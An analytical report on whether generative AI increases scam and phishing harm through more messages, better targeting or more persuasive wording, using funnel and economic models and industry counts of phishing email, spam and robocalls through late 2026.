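To estimate how the rate from one stage to the next changed, a researcher needs counts at both stages, before and after the change. Suppose a mail provider knows that delivered messages rose from 200,000 to 600,000 and replies rose from 600 to 1,800. Replies were 0.3% of delivered messages in both periods, so all the growth in replies came from more deliveries. If deliveries had stayed at 200,000, the same rise in replies would have meant that the response rate had tripled. To tell whether the extra deliveries came from more sending or weaker filtering, the provider would also need the number of messages sent.

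These counts show which factor grew, but not whether AI caused the growth. Messages could have become cheaper to send, or a recession could have made people keener on job offers, so a researcher also needs a comparison that separates AI's effect from other causes. Suppose deliveries tripled among scammers who adopted LLMs and doubled among those who didn't, while the response rate rose by 20% among adopters and stayed the same among the others. The estimated effect of AI would be to multiply deliveries by 1.5 (3 divided by 2) and the response rate by 1.2. This assumes the two groups would have changed by the same proportions without LLMs, which could easily be wrong if the more ambitious scammers adopted them first.

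*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) is a before-and-after study with much less data. Luu and Samuel looked for a change in the level or trend of 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A jump in scam reports at that date could come from more messages, more convincing ones or more people deciding to report, because the series covers only one stage. It could also have a cause unrelated to AI, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in the same month. Luu and Samuel note that a control series would help rule out other explanations.

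### Hard cases

**Personal details in every message.** Suppose an LLM looks up each of the million recipients and mentions their employer. The same people get the same number of messages, so any rise in the response rate is a persuasion effect, however little the details cost. Someone who counted only personalised emails might see their number rise from a thousand to a million and mistake this for a volume effect.

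The cost does affect how many messages a scammer can afford. Heiding and colleagues put it at about four cents per email in 2024, including the online research, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives $0.002 to $0.004 for generating the email. A million emails would cost about $40,000 at the first estimate and at most $4,000 at the second. The invented campaign earned $30,000, so at four cents per email, personalisation would cover its cost only if it more than doubled the response rate. At the lower price, an increase of about 13% would be enough. A scammer on a fixed budget might also personalise the emails and send fewer of them, which would make the volume effect negative.

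If the scammer uses research on victims to decide whom to skip, that part of the change comes from targeting. The research could also increase the amount each victim pays. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggested that LLMs could make hacking more profitable through blackmail tailored to the victim, but judged such attacks probably still too expensive at the time.

**Translation into a new language.** C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, reports that scam compounds in Southeast Asia use ChatGPT, Google Translate and DeepL to overcome language barriers and reach more targets. Suppose the invented scammer keeps the English mailing and adds a million messages in Portuguese, which 2% of readers answer instead of 1%. If the other rates stay the same, the English mailing gets 600 replies and the Portuguese one gets 1,200. Together, the two mailings again produce 90 victims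 and $90,000 in losses.

The Portuguese mailing reaches new people, which is a volume effect, and they happen to answer more readily, which is a targeting effect. No one who received a message before has become easier to persuade. Pooling the two mailings would hide this, because twice the messages and a response rate of 1.5% look like a mixture of volume and persuasion. The logarithmic method can't be applied to the Portuguese mailing alone, because it started from zero and growth from zero is undefined. Murray and colleagues raise the same difficulty for attacks that no one currently attempts.

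By contrast, if Portuguese speakers who were already on the list reply more often to more fluent messages, that increase is a persuasion effect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* considers generative AI a likely contributor to the global rise in business email compromise attempts, because it can translate with a sense of regional context and tone. Better tone should persuade more recipients, so both volume and persuasiveness could be rising, but a count of attempts can confirm only the rise in volume.

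If a scammer rewords one message many times and sends each person one version, and the versions are equally convincing, the rewording can only affect the pass rate. If the scammer sends five versions to each person, the number of messages rises fivefold but the number of people contacted stays the same, so volume increases when counted by message but not when counted by person. If the scammer tests the versions and keeps the one that gets the most replies, the later messages will have a persuasion effect.

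Filters affect experiments too. Heiding and colleagues took the ordinary phishing email for their control group from their own spam, and many mail programs blocked it, so they edited it until every program they tested accepted it. This kept filtering from distorting the comparison of click rates, but it also means the comparison can't show how much LLMs help scammers get past filters.

A chatbot that answers every reply could raise the payment rate without making any conversation more convincing. Suppose the scammer in the baseline had time to answer only 200 of the 600 people who replied, and 30 of those 200 paid. A chatbot that answered all 600 with the same success rate would find 90 victims, raising the payment rate from 5% to 15% of repliers. To detect this, a researcher would have to count the conversations the scammer pursued, then split the payment rate into the share of repliers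 pursued and the share of those pursued who paid.

The other 400 people would probably be worse prospects, since Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers drop the least promising targets. Herley's model explains why they do. At $1,000 per victim, a $50 conversation is worthwhile only if the person has at least a 5% chance of paying. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $1, a 0.1% chance is enough.

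If 3% of the 400 paid, the chatbot would add 12 victims, for a total of 42. The payment rate would rise from 5% to 7%, while the share of pursued conversations that ended in payment would fall from 15% to 7%. A researcher with only the chat logs might conclude that the chatbot was less persuasive than the human scammer, even if it did just as well with the original 200. If it did better with those 200, the improvement would be a persuasion effect.

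### Who expects what

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, expect drastic increases in both. They report that full automation cuts the cost of a phishing attack by more than 95% with equal or greater success, which would make personalised emails as cheap as mass mailings. Their prediction about quality is mostly about a change in the kind of email people receive. In the experiment they describe, emails written by GPT-4 got fewer clicks than those written by human experts. Quality could still rise if scammers sent personalised emails to people who would otherwise have received generic spam, which would be a persuasion effect.

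How much of AI's effect comes from volume depends on which older method it is compared with. In the cost model of the later study by Heiding and colleagues on automated spear phishing, an ordinary phishing email takes 15 minutes of work, an expert's takes 30 minutes and an automated one takes one minute. Their click rates were 11.5%, 54.2% and 53.8%. Compared with ordinary emails, an hour of work with AI produces 15 times as many emails and 4.7 times as many clicks per email, or 70 times as many clicks in all. On a logarithmic scale, about 64% of that increase comes from volume. Compared with the expert's emails, the whole increase comes from volume, because AI produces 30 times as many emails with practically the same click rate.

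The time estimates are rough, and a mass mailer doesn't spend 15 minutes on each recipient, so the comparison with ordinary phishing probably overstates the volume effect. The model also assumes that clicks on all types of email lead to payment at the same rate. Heiding and colleagues had no credible data on that rate for scams, so they borrowed values from legitimate marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%. At US wages, the choice of rate changes the estimated result of automated phishing from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour.

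The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) puts more weight on cost and volume. In *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026) write that the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90% or more once AI agents can do the whole job without human help. They expect many more attacks, and say successful scams and fraud could at least double. They also expect live deepfake video to make scams more convincing, and agents to test tactics and share the ones that work.

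On these numbers, the average attack could become less successful. At a tenth of the cost, the same budget covers ten times as many attacks. If successes only doubled, the success rate per attack would fall to a fifth of what it was. Wesselink and colleagues may have in mind a smaller rise in attacks or a much larger rise in successes, but they give no figure for the number of attacks, so their forecast can't be split into the effect of more attacks and the effect of more persuasive ones.

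Murray and colleagues conclude that AI helps with both "quantity" and "quality", and that no single factor drives the increase in risk across their nine scenarios. Simple phishing had the largest overall increase in risk from the AI systems of late 2025, and one of the two largest increases in volume. But the phishing estimates came from LLMs simulating experts. In a ransomware scenario that nine human experts also assessed, the LLMs' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. A similar bias in the phishing scenario would make volume look less important than it is.

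The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges it "very likely" that AI contributed to the growth of phishing in 2024 and 2025, because AI systems can clearly do the task and several sources report attackers using them. But it finds that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled fraud are limited. It also warns that causation is hard to establish for cyberattacks generally, and that better detection could explain some of the recorded increase. Its two reasons for the "very likely" judgement would hold equally well if scammers were using AI only to send more messages or only to write better ones.

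## Why sending more can change the later rates

The volume effect described so far assumes that a scammer can send more messages while every later rate stays the same. In practice, the extra messages may reach worse prospects, trigger filters, bring in more replies than the scammer can answer or produce more payments than they can collect. A rise in volume alone could therefore lower the rates at several later stages.

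### Less promising people, and the same people again

A scammer who writes to the best prospects first will get a lower response rate each time the list grows. Of the invented 60,000 readers, 6,000 answer 5.5% of the time and 54,000 answer 0.5% of the time. Writing only to the first group brings 330 replies. Adding the second group makes the mailing ten times as large but brings only 270 more replies, so the response rate falls from 5.5% to 1%.

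Many mass mailers don't rank their targets, though. If their first million addresses were drawn arbitrarily from a much larger supply, the second million will contain about the same mix of people, and the response rate should hold. The objection therefore applies mainly to selective scams, and to mass scams once the supply of new people runs low. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) thought phishing had already reached that point, citing a Gartner estimate that 66% of the population had received phishing emails. Since then, translation may have let scammers reach groups that few of them could write to before.

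When new addresses run out, extra messages go to people who have already received some. Suppose each message has a probability p of getting a response, independently of the others. A person ignores all k messages with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one response is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Saturation matters only once a sizeable share of people have responded. In the invented campaign, 0.3% of delivered messages get a reply. Sending each person ten messages would get replies from 2.96% of people, close to the 3% that simple multiplication gives. Sending each person a hundred would get replies from 26%, compared with 30% by multiplication.

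The experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) can be used to check the formula. A company sent eight different simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, and the employees clicked on 5.67% of them. The formula predicts that 37.3% of employees would click at least once, but only 32.1% did, so eight emails caught only 5.7 times as many people as an average single email. The formula also predicts that 19% of those who clicked would click more than once, but 31% did.

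The predictions are wrong because the formula gives everyone the same p. Some of the variation in p came from the experiment, since two thirds of the employees saw warnings on the emails. Employees who saw warnings clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, and the others clicked on 10%. Applying the formula to each warning group separately lowers the prediction to 35.4%. The remaining gap probably reflects differences between people. For example, employees aged 18 and 19 clicked more than other age groups. As the most susceptible people respond, new victims increasingly have to come from people who are unlikely ever to click.

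A count of clicks would miss this kind of saturation, because the same person can click again. It appears only when researchers count people.

### Whether repetition makes people warier

The formula also assumes that the eighth message works as well as the first, though later messages may work less well. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns and almost three million emails at six institutions. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns, 17.9% in the next five and 13.4% after that. But the later campaigns also tended to take place in later years, when staff, training and the emails themselves may have been different, and these medians aren't adjusted for those differences.

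Finding out about a mistake doesn't reliably make people more careful either. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the company assigned half of the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for an email. That half clicked 3,593 times in all, and the other half clicked 3,087 times.

Another reason to expect a lower response rate is that people in laboratory studies are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 40% of targets when 10% of trials contained one, and 58% when half did. *You shall not pass* found the same pattern in identity checks, where participants made more errors on whichever type of ID was rarer, matching or mismatched. If inboxes worked the same way, each scam would become easier to spot as scams became more common.

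Even then, sending more scams would probably increase the number that people miss. When targets rose from 10% to 50% of trials, the share that participants missed fell from 60% to 42%. With the number of ordinary trials fixed, that rise means nine times as many targets, so the number missed would still rise about sixfold. The comparison is loose, because the participants knew they were looking for something and most people reading email are not.

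### One pool of money for all scammers

Scammers also compete with each other. Herley and Florêncio compare phishing to fishing in open waters, where each boat reduces the catch of the rest. In their model, X is the pool of money that phishers could steal, and it grows by f(X) per unit of time. Each stolen dollar removes m dollars from the pool, where m is at least 1 because a victim may become more careful with whatever is left. If the pool is stable, the amount stolen is

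H = f(X) / m

The more total effort phishers make, the less there is left to steal. They steal little when total effort is very low or very high, so the total stolen peaks somewhere in between. New phishers keep joining as long as the average takings beat what they could earn elsewhere, and this pushes total effort past the peak. Automation lowers the cost of an attempt, which draws in still more effort and reduces the total stolen. On this view, a rising count of phishing messages is a sign of poor returns.

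The prediction that cheaper phishing lowers losses holds only if costs are already low. Suppose the amount stolen, in arbitrary units, is 4E(1 − E), where E is total effort. This peaks at 1 when E is 0.5. Average takings per unit of effort are 4(1 − E), and new phishers stop joining when this equals the cost of a unit of effort.

| Cost per unit of effort | Effort at which newcomers stop arriving | Total stolen |
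|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Cutting the cost from 3 to 2 raises the total stolen, while cutting it from 1 to 0.4 halves the total. Herley and Florêncio recognise the high-cost case but treat phishing as not viable at all there, although some phishers in this example still break even at a cost of 3. Mass phishing in 2008 may well have been cheap enough to belong in the lower rows. A romance scam that takes weeks of human labour could belong in the upper rows, where LLMs would raise losses. Nobody has measured the curve for either kind of scam, and Herley and Florêncio don't estimate the size of the pool.

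This competition would lower the response and payment rates of every scammer who targets the same people, including those who send no more than before. It would also make it harder to compare scammers who use LLMs with those who don't, because some of the LLM users' extra victims would otherwise have been victims of the other group.

### Filters and reports from recipients

Filters look for signs of bulk sending, so three times as many messages may produce less than three times as many deliveries. Recipients also help filters by reporting messages that get through. Employees in *Phishing in Organizations* reported 9.4% of the simulated emails. If each copy has a 9.4% chance of being reported, the formula for repeated messages gives ten copies sent to the same company a 63% chance of at least one report, and a hundred copies are almost certain to draw one. The company can then block the remaining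 copies. People at home, who have no advertised reporting button, probably report messages less often.

Varied wording could offset some of this, because a report of one email is less useful for identifying others that are worded differently. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes scammers using LLMs to fill dozens or hundreds of fake web pages with different text, which makes the pages harder to detect with rules that look for specific phrases. But emails with different wording can still share a sender, a link or a bank account. Buying extra domains can keep the pass rate up, but it costs money.

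If filters do catch more, the pass rate falls even though recipients behave the same way. The measured response rate could even rise, because filters may remove the crudest messages first and leave the more convincing ones in the inbox.

### Answering the replies

More messages also bring more replies, and someone has to answer them. Suppose a scammer has time for only 600 conversations. Tripling the messages brings 1,800 replies, but if the scammer picks 600 of them at random, there are still only 30 victims, and the payment rate drops from 5% to 1.7%.

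Herley's model shows how a scammer should respond to this cost. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each viable person brings a net gain of G, and each conversation with anyone else costs C. The scammer ends up talking to a fraction tp of the viable people and a fraction fp of the others. In a population of N people,

expected profit = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

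Talking to everyone is profitable only if d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who are viable, G is what each victim brings in, and C is the cost of a failed conversation. If 1% of people are viable, G must be more than 99 times C. Otherwise the scammer needs to be selective, and should stop when the failed conversations needed to find one more viable person would cost as much as that person would bring in.

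The absurd opening email in an advance-fee scam screens out people who are unlikely to pay. Herley cites a website's collection of such emails in which 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. He accepts that a more plausible story would find more victims, but argues that they would not make up for the time lost on everyone else who replied.

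*LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Raghavan reposted on Schneier on Security, argues that LLMs remove this constraint. One scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language, day and night. LLMs' tendency to confidently make things up, a fault in most other uses, would help them respond to whatever a target says.

We can use Herley's example to estimate what cheaper conversations would do. He assumes that 1% of people are viable and that a victim brings in nine times the cost of a failed conversation, say $900 against $100. When shown one viable and one non-viable person, the scammer can pick out the viable one 90% of the time. The first column of figures below follows from his results. The second applies the same curve after the cost of a failed conversation falls to one eleventh of its original level, with everything else fixed.

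| Per 100,000 people who receive the email | $100 per failed conversation | About $9 per failed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer talks to | 1,630 | 18,800 |
| Victims | 340 | 820 |
| Payment rate | 21% | 4.3% |
| Scammer's profit | about $180,000 | about $570,000 |

The scammer sends the same number of emails in both cases, but writes a less absurd one when conversations are cheap. Replies rise more than elevenfold and the payment rate falls to a fifth of what it was, so the number of victims more than doubles. The scam would seem less effective to anyone who saw only the payment rate. The higher response rate would look like better persuasion, although the underlying cause is cheaper labour.

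Cheap conversations also let a scammer afford a long run without a victim. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a payment, a scammer has a 37% chance of going through 1,000 of them without a victim. That run would cost $20,000 at $20 per conversation, enough to ruin a small operation, but only $20 at two cents per conversation.

Schneier and Raghavan's second claim is that a subtle and flexible chatbot could win over people who would never believe a story about a Nigerian prince. In Herley's terms, d would rise, which would matter much more than the cost. If 10% of people were viable instead of 1%, the scammer would find about 8,200 victims per 100,000 people even at the original $100 per failed conversation, 24 times as many as before. The essay has no measurements to support either claim. Experiments on AI conversation can test the second by measuring how often a chatbot gets people to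 comply.

### Collecting the money

A scammer may also run out of safe ways to receive money before running out of people willing to pay. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) makes this argument about stolen bank passwords. US rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it, and banks can reverse domestic transfers. A thief therefore needs someone to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one.

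That person is the money mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief moves $100 from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim discovers the theft, the bank restores the victim's $100 and takes $100 back from the mule. In effect, the thief has stolen $90 from the mule. If the mule can't repay, the bank bears the loss. Each mule is useful only until one of the victims notices, and sending too much through one account makes the bank suspicious.

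Florêncio and Herley conclude that mules are the bottleneck and that thieves already hold more passwords than they can use. If so, preventing a few password thefts wouldn't reduce fraud, and stealing more passwords wouldn't increase it. Their main evidence is that stolen passwords sold for only about 5% of the money in the accounts. But in earlier work they attributed the low price to the number of cheats selling worthless data in underground markets, so the price alone doesn't establish a shortage of mules.

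The limit is probably looser for scams in which victims send the money themselves, because banks reverse fewer of those payments. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the instant payment service Zelle. In 2023 the three largest banks that own Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time, compared with 38% for unauthorised transactions. But scammers still commonly use mule accounts to receive and move the money, and banks can close those accounts.

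The funnel can include this limit:

victims = the smaller of (people ready to pay) and (payments the scammer can collect)

Suppose the invented scammer has five mule accounts, and each can take ten payments before the bank closes it. The 30 victims of the original campaign fit within the limit of 50 payments. With three times the messages, 90 people are ready to pay but only 50 can. The payment rate falls from 5% to 2.8%, and losses reach $50,000 instead of $90,000. If the scammer takes payments from the 50 people with the most money, the mean loss per victim will rise, although no one has become easier to persuade.

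Satyam and colleagues simulated a limit of this kind. In their model, an automated scammer talks to both victims and "scambaiting" bots, which pose as victims to learn the details of mule accounts and report them. The scammer starts with 50 accounts and can't replace them. About 30% of the contacts are bots, and the scammer loses an account whenever a bot gets its details. At 1,000 contacts a day, the accounts ran out after 0.68 days and 681 conversations. At 8,000 contacts a day, they ran out after 0.08 days and 672 conversations, and the scammer's average payoff per conversation was nearly the same.

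This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The bots obtained account details in about 24% of their conversations, so the scammer lost roughly one account for every 14 conversations, and 50 accounts would last for about 700 conversations. Contacting people faster used up the accounts sooner without changing that total. If the scammer could recruit new accounts, the rate of recruitment would determine the number of victims per year.

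Satyam and colleagues also spread the same number of bots over eight times as many contacts, which lowered the bots' share. The campaign then lasted 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077, and the average payoff nearly doubled. Sending more messages therefore helps the scammer a great deal if they reach people the bots don't cover.

All of this comes from a model, not field data, and Satyam and colleagues say their thresholds are not forecasts. The unscaled versions of the campaign, which apparently had the same settings, lasted from 681 to 1,077 conversations, so small differences between runs mean little. The model also leaves out the way Florêncio and Herley expect scammers to lose most mules. In the simulation, the scammer never loses an account because of a real victim's payment, however many victims complain to their banks.

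Mule capacity may grow with message volume. Scammers recruit unwitting mules through fake job offers and romance scams, which are funnels of their own, and they can use an LLM to write to more potential mules as well as more potential victims.

Cryptocurrency could loosen the limit further. Victims can send coins directly to a scammer's address without a mule, the payment is irreversible, and a new address costs almost nothing to create. But the victim usually has to buy the coins through a bank or an exchange that might block the purchase. The scammer also eventually has to turn the coins into ordinary money, possibly with the help of mules. No published study appears to have measured whether scammers who take cryptocurrency can collect more payments than those who rely on bank accounts.

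### What to expect from a rise in volume

The earlier predictions were that a pure rise in volume would leave every rate unchanged. The table below still assumes that the wording is no more persuasive than before, but it allows for saturation, filters, limited labour and limits on collecting money.

| | Simple prediction | Revised prediction | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Up | Up | None |
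| Pass rate | Same | Same or down | Filters and reports notice bulk sending |
| Open rate | Same | Same or down | Worse prospects, or recipients who have grown warier |
| Response rate | Same | Same or down; up if the scammer stops screening | Worse prospects and wariness; cheap conversations allow a less absurd opening |
| Payment rate | Same | Same or down | Unanswered replies, less promising repliers, too few accounts |
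| Number of victims | Up in proportion | Up by less, or flat at the collection limit; up by more if cheap conversations let the scammer stop screening | The changes above combined |
| Loss per victim (mean) | Same | Same, or up at the collection limit | The scammer favours people with more money |
| Total loss | Up in proportion | Usually up by less; down if scammers exhaust a shared pool | The changes above combined |

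These side effects can hide an increase in persuasiveness. Suppose messages triple, but bulk sending cuts the pass rate from 20% to 16% and saturation cuts the response rate from 1% to 0.8%. The invented campaign then has about 58 victims instead of 90. If the messages also become 25% more persuasive, the response rate returns to 1% and the number of victims rises to 72. A researcher comparing response rates before and after would find no change and might attribute the whole increase in victims to volume, even though the better wording added about 14 of them. Sending the old and new messages to random halves of the same list over the same period would reveal the difference in persuasiveness, because saturation would affect both halves equally.

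## Messages sent and messages that pass the filter

To separate volume from persuasion, we first need to know how many scam messages scammers send and how many of them recipients can see. Most of the large figures that technology companies publish count only the messages that one company recognised as malicious, not all those sent.

### Who can count messages

Scammers know best how many messages they send, but outsiders other than the Storm researchers have seldom seen their records. Email providers can count the emails sent to their customers, phone companies can count the calls and texts they carry, and social media platforms can count the ads they show. Microsoft (2025) reports screening an average of 5 billion emails a day. But each company sees only its own traffic, and it can count scams only if it can tell them apart from ordinary messages.

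A published total is therefore usually the number of scam messages that arrived multiplied by the share the company detected. Suppose 10 million scam emails reach a provider each month and its filter catches 98% of them. The provider reports 9.8 million, and 200,000 land in inboxes. If the filter improves to 99%, the reported total rises by about 1%, to 9.9 million, while the number in inboxes halves. The total can also jump when a provider starts detecting a type of scam it used to mistake for ordinary mail, even if scammers send no more messages than before.

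Definitions also differ widely. Microsoft's quarterly *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports 7.6 billion detected phishing emails for April to June 2026. That is about 84 million a day, or less than 2% of the daily email volume Microsoft said it was screening a year earlier. Kaspersky (2026) classes 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because spam includes unsolicited advertising as well as scams.

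### How much spam LLMs write

The most careful evidence on AI use at the sending stage comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyses hundreds of thousands of spam and business email compromise messages that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

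Nobody can be certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a given email. But people almost certainly wrote the scam emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any that a detector flags as AI-written are false alarms. Hao and colleagues used these older emails to calibrate three detection methods. They also had LLMs write a varied set of emails to see how many each method would miss.

The two checks make it possible to correct the raw results. If s is the true share of LLM-written emails, t the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

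share flagged = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a detector flags 2% of emails from before ChatGPT and 40% of emails from a later month. If it catches every LLM-written email, the true share of LLM-written emails in that month is about 39%. If it catches only 80% of them, the true share is about 49%. Assuming that the detector misses nothing therefore gives a minimum for the true share.

All three methods showed a steady rise in LLM use after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in the corpus in April 2025. The estimates assume that the false-alarm rate from 2022 still held in 2025, which might not be true if human-written spam had changed in style or subject. But the change would have to be very large to produce a figure of 51%.

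Barracuda links the lower figure for business email compromise to the precision of these attacks, which typically target a senior person. The emails may also be too short for an LLM to improve much. In Microsoft's data for the second quarter of 2026, 87% to 92% of first emails in such attacks were generic openers like "Are you at your desk?" Messages this short also give a detector little text to judge, so the 14% could be an underestimate.

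The LLM-written emails were more formal than the others, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language, but they were no more urgent in tone. Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their text and have not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

Hao and colleagues also found what seemed to be several reworded versions of the same email. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past defences and drew more clicks. Such testing could raise the pass rate, the response rate or both, but the corpus doesn't record clicks or replies, so it can't show which. In an interview for Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025), Hao named evading spam filters and reducing errors as the two main uses of AI. But the researchers studied only emails that Barracuda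 had detected, so they couldn't measure how often the evasion worked.

### AI's share and AI's effect

The share of spam that LLMs write doesn't determine the total, so AI could write half of all spam without having doubled it. The table shows three ways the LLM-written share could reach 51% at an invented provider that detected a million spam emails per month before LLMs existed.

| | Human-written | LLM-written | Total |
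|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Scammers switch to LLMs and send as much as before | 490,000 | 510,000 | 1,000,000 |
| LLM-written spam is all additional | 1,000,000 | 1,041,000 | 2,041,000 |
| Scammers switch to LLMs and send half as much | 245,000 | 255,000 | 500,000 |

For business email compromise, the 14% share means that the possible increase is much smaller. Even if every LLM-written message had been added to an unchanged number of human-written ones, the total would have risen by only 16%. The evidence of polishing also suggests that LLM-written emails often replaced human-written ones, since someone who asks an LLM to tidy up an email would probably have sent it anyway. The reworded versions are harder to classify, because a scammer could send them either instead of identical copies or in addition to them.

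The share doesn't measure success either. The 510,000 LLM-written emails in the second row could get exactly as many replies as the emails they replaced.

The LLM-written share of emails may also be different in the inbox than among the emails a filter catches. Suppose scammers send a million emails of each kind, and a filter catches 99% of the human-written ones and 98% of the LLM-written ones. Of the caught emails, 49.7% are LLM-written, so a researcher who studied only those would find almost equal numbers of each kind. But 20,000 LLM-written emails reach inboxes, compared with 10,000 human-written ones, so the LLM-written share there is 67%. If the catch rates were swapped, it would be 33%. Barracuda's figure of 51% for AI-written spam applies to emails the company had caught, although its title places that spam "in your inbox".

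A share of successful attacks is just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that 23% of the break-ins Microsoft's response teams examined in the year to June 2026 began with phishing, up from 7% the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* names generative AI as a likely contributor, and also reports that social engineering fell from 15% to 7% of incidents. That category must exclude phishing, which alone accounted for 23%. Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than the tripling of phishing alone. If responders had begun to sort borderline cases differently, that would explain some of the tripling. The remaining rise could come from more emails, better emails or fewer break-ins by other routes.

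### Message volumes up to late 2026

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, a drop of 8%. The monthly number fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

Microsoft's account of the quarter centres on its action in March against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools. Emails linked to the service averaged 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 and had fallen to 1.2 million by June. But the service had been sending less than 1% of the phishing emails that Microsoft detects, so its decline can't directly explain a fall of about 300 million a month, although other scammers may have become more cautious. Email phishing then rose sharply at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter.

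In the second quarter, Microsoft's monthly number fell by about a tenth, while APWG's counts of phishing sites and campaigns both rose. APWG counts subject lines as campaigns, so scammers who use LLMs to vary their subject lines would raise the campaign count without sending more emails.

Microsoft's monthly count of business email compromise emails has been flat apart from one spike. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million in April 2026, more than double any previous month, and attributes the spike to a few large campaigns. The count was 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June, in line with the previous year.

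A campaign on 1 June shows that scammers need little AI to send emails in bulk. In under three hours, it reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations with emails that posed as messages from executives. Microsoft attributes the scale to scripts that filled in names and addresses and sent the emails automatically. Scammers had such software long before LLMs, so the effort of writing the text may not have limited how many emails they sent.

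Kaspersky's longer spam series shows a fall from 56% of email traffic in 2017 (Bisson, 2018) to just under 45% in 2025, or from 1.27 spam emails per legitimate email to 0.82. If LLM-written spam had doubled this ratio since 2022, spam would have made up only about 29% of traffic in 2022, so its share would have had to fall by about half in five years and then rebound. That seems unlikely. But the ratio also depends on how much legitimate email people send, so the absolute number of spam emails could still have grown. Kaspersky also reports that its users encountered over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, though many scam emails have no attachment.

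For phone calls, the longest series comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and estimates US totals from the calls its users receive. It counts all robocalls (automated calls), including legitimate ones such as payment reminders. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives totals of 52.8 billion for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025, and a range of 50 to 55 billion over five years. YouMail's *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend as Consumers Received More Than 4.3 Billion* (2026) reports 48.7 billion for the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022. The monthly number had been rising slowly again since October 2025, and July's 4.35 billion was about the same as a year earlier.

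The number of unwanted calls is less reliable. ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* cites an analysis by the consumer group PIRG in which scam and other unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026. But during that time YouMail changed how it classifies calls. In YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026), telemarketing and scam calls fall by 24%, or about 0.6 billion, in one month, while legitimate notifications rise by about 0.5 billion. So most of that month's fall probably happened because calls were relabeled. Even the corrected category mixes scams with legal telemarketing.

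The steepest growth is on a newer channel, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service Teams. Microsoft found that malicious calls through Teams had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. In many of them, callers pretended to be from their target's IT help desk. A growing share of the calls went unanswered, were rejected or ended quickly, so the number of conversations rose less than the number of attempts.

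| Series | What the company counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email (Microsoft) | Emails it detected | 8.3 billion, January to March 2026 | 7.6 billion, April to June 2026, then a sharp rise in September |
| Business email compromise (Microsoft) | Emails it detected | Nearly 9 million, April 2026 | 3.9 million, June 2026 |
| Spam (Kaspersky) | Share of email traffic | 56%, 2017 | 44.99%, 2025 |
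| Robocalls (YouMail) | Estimated US total, legitimate calls included | 52.5 billion, 2025 | 48.7 billion, 12 months to July 2026 |
| Teams calls (Microsoft) | Malicious attempts per week | Mid-2025 level | Nearly ten times that level, end of June 2026 |

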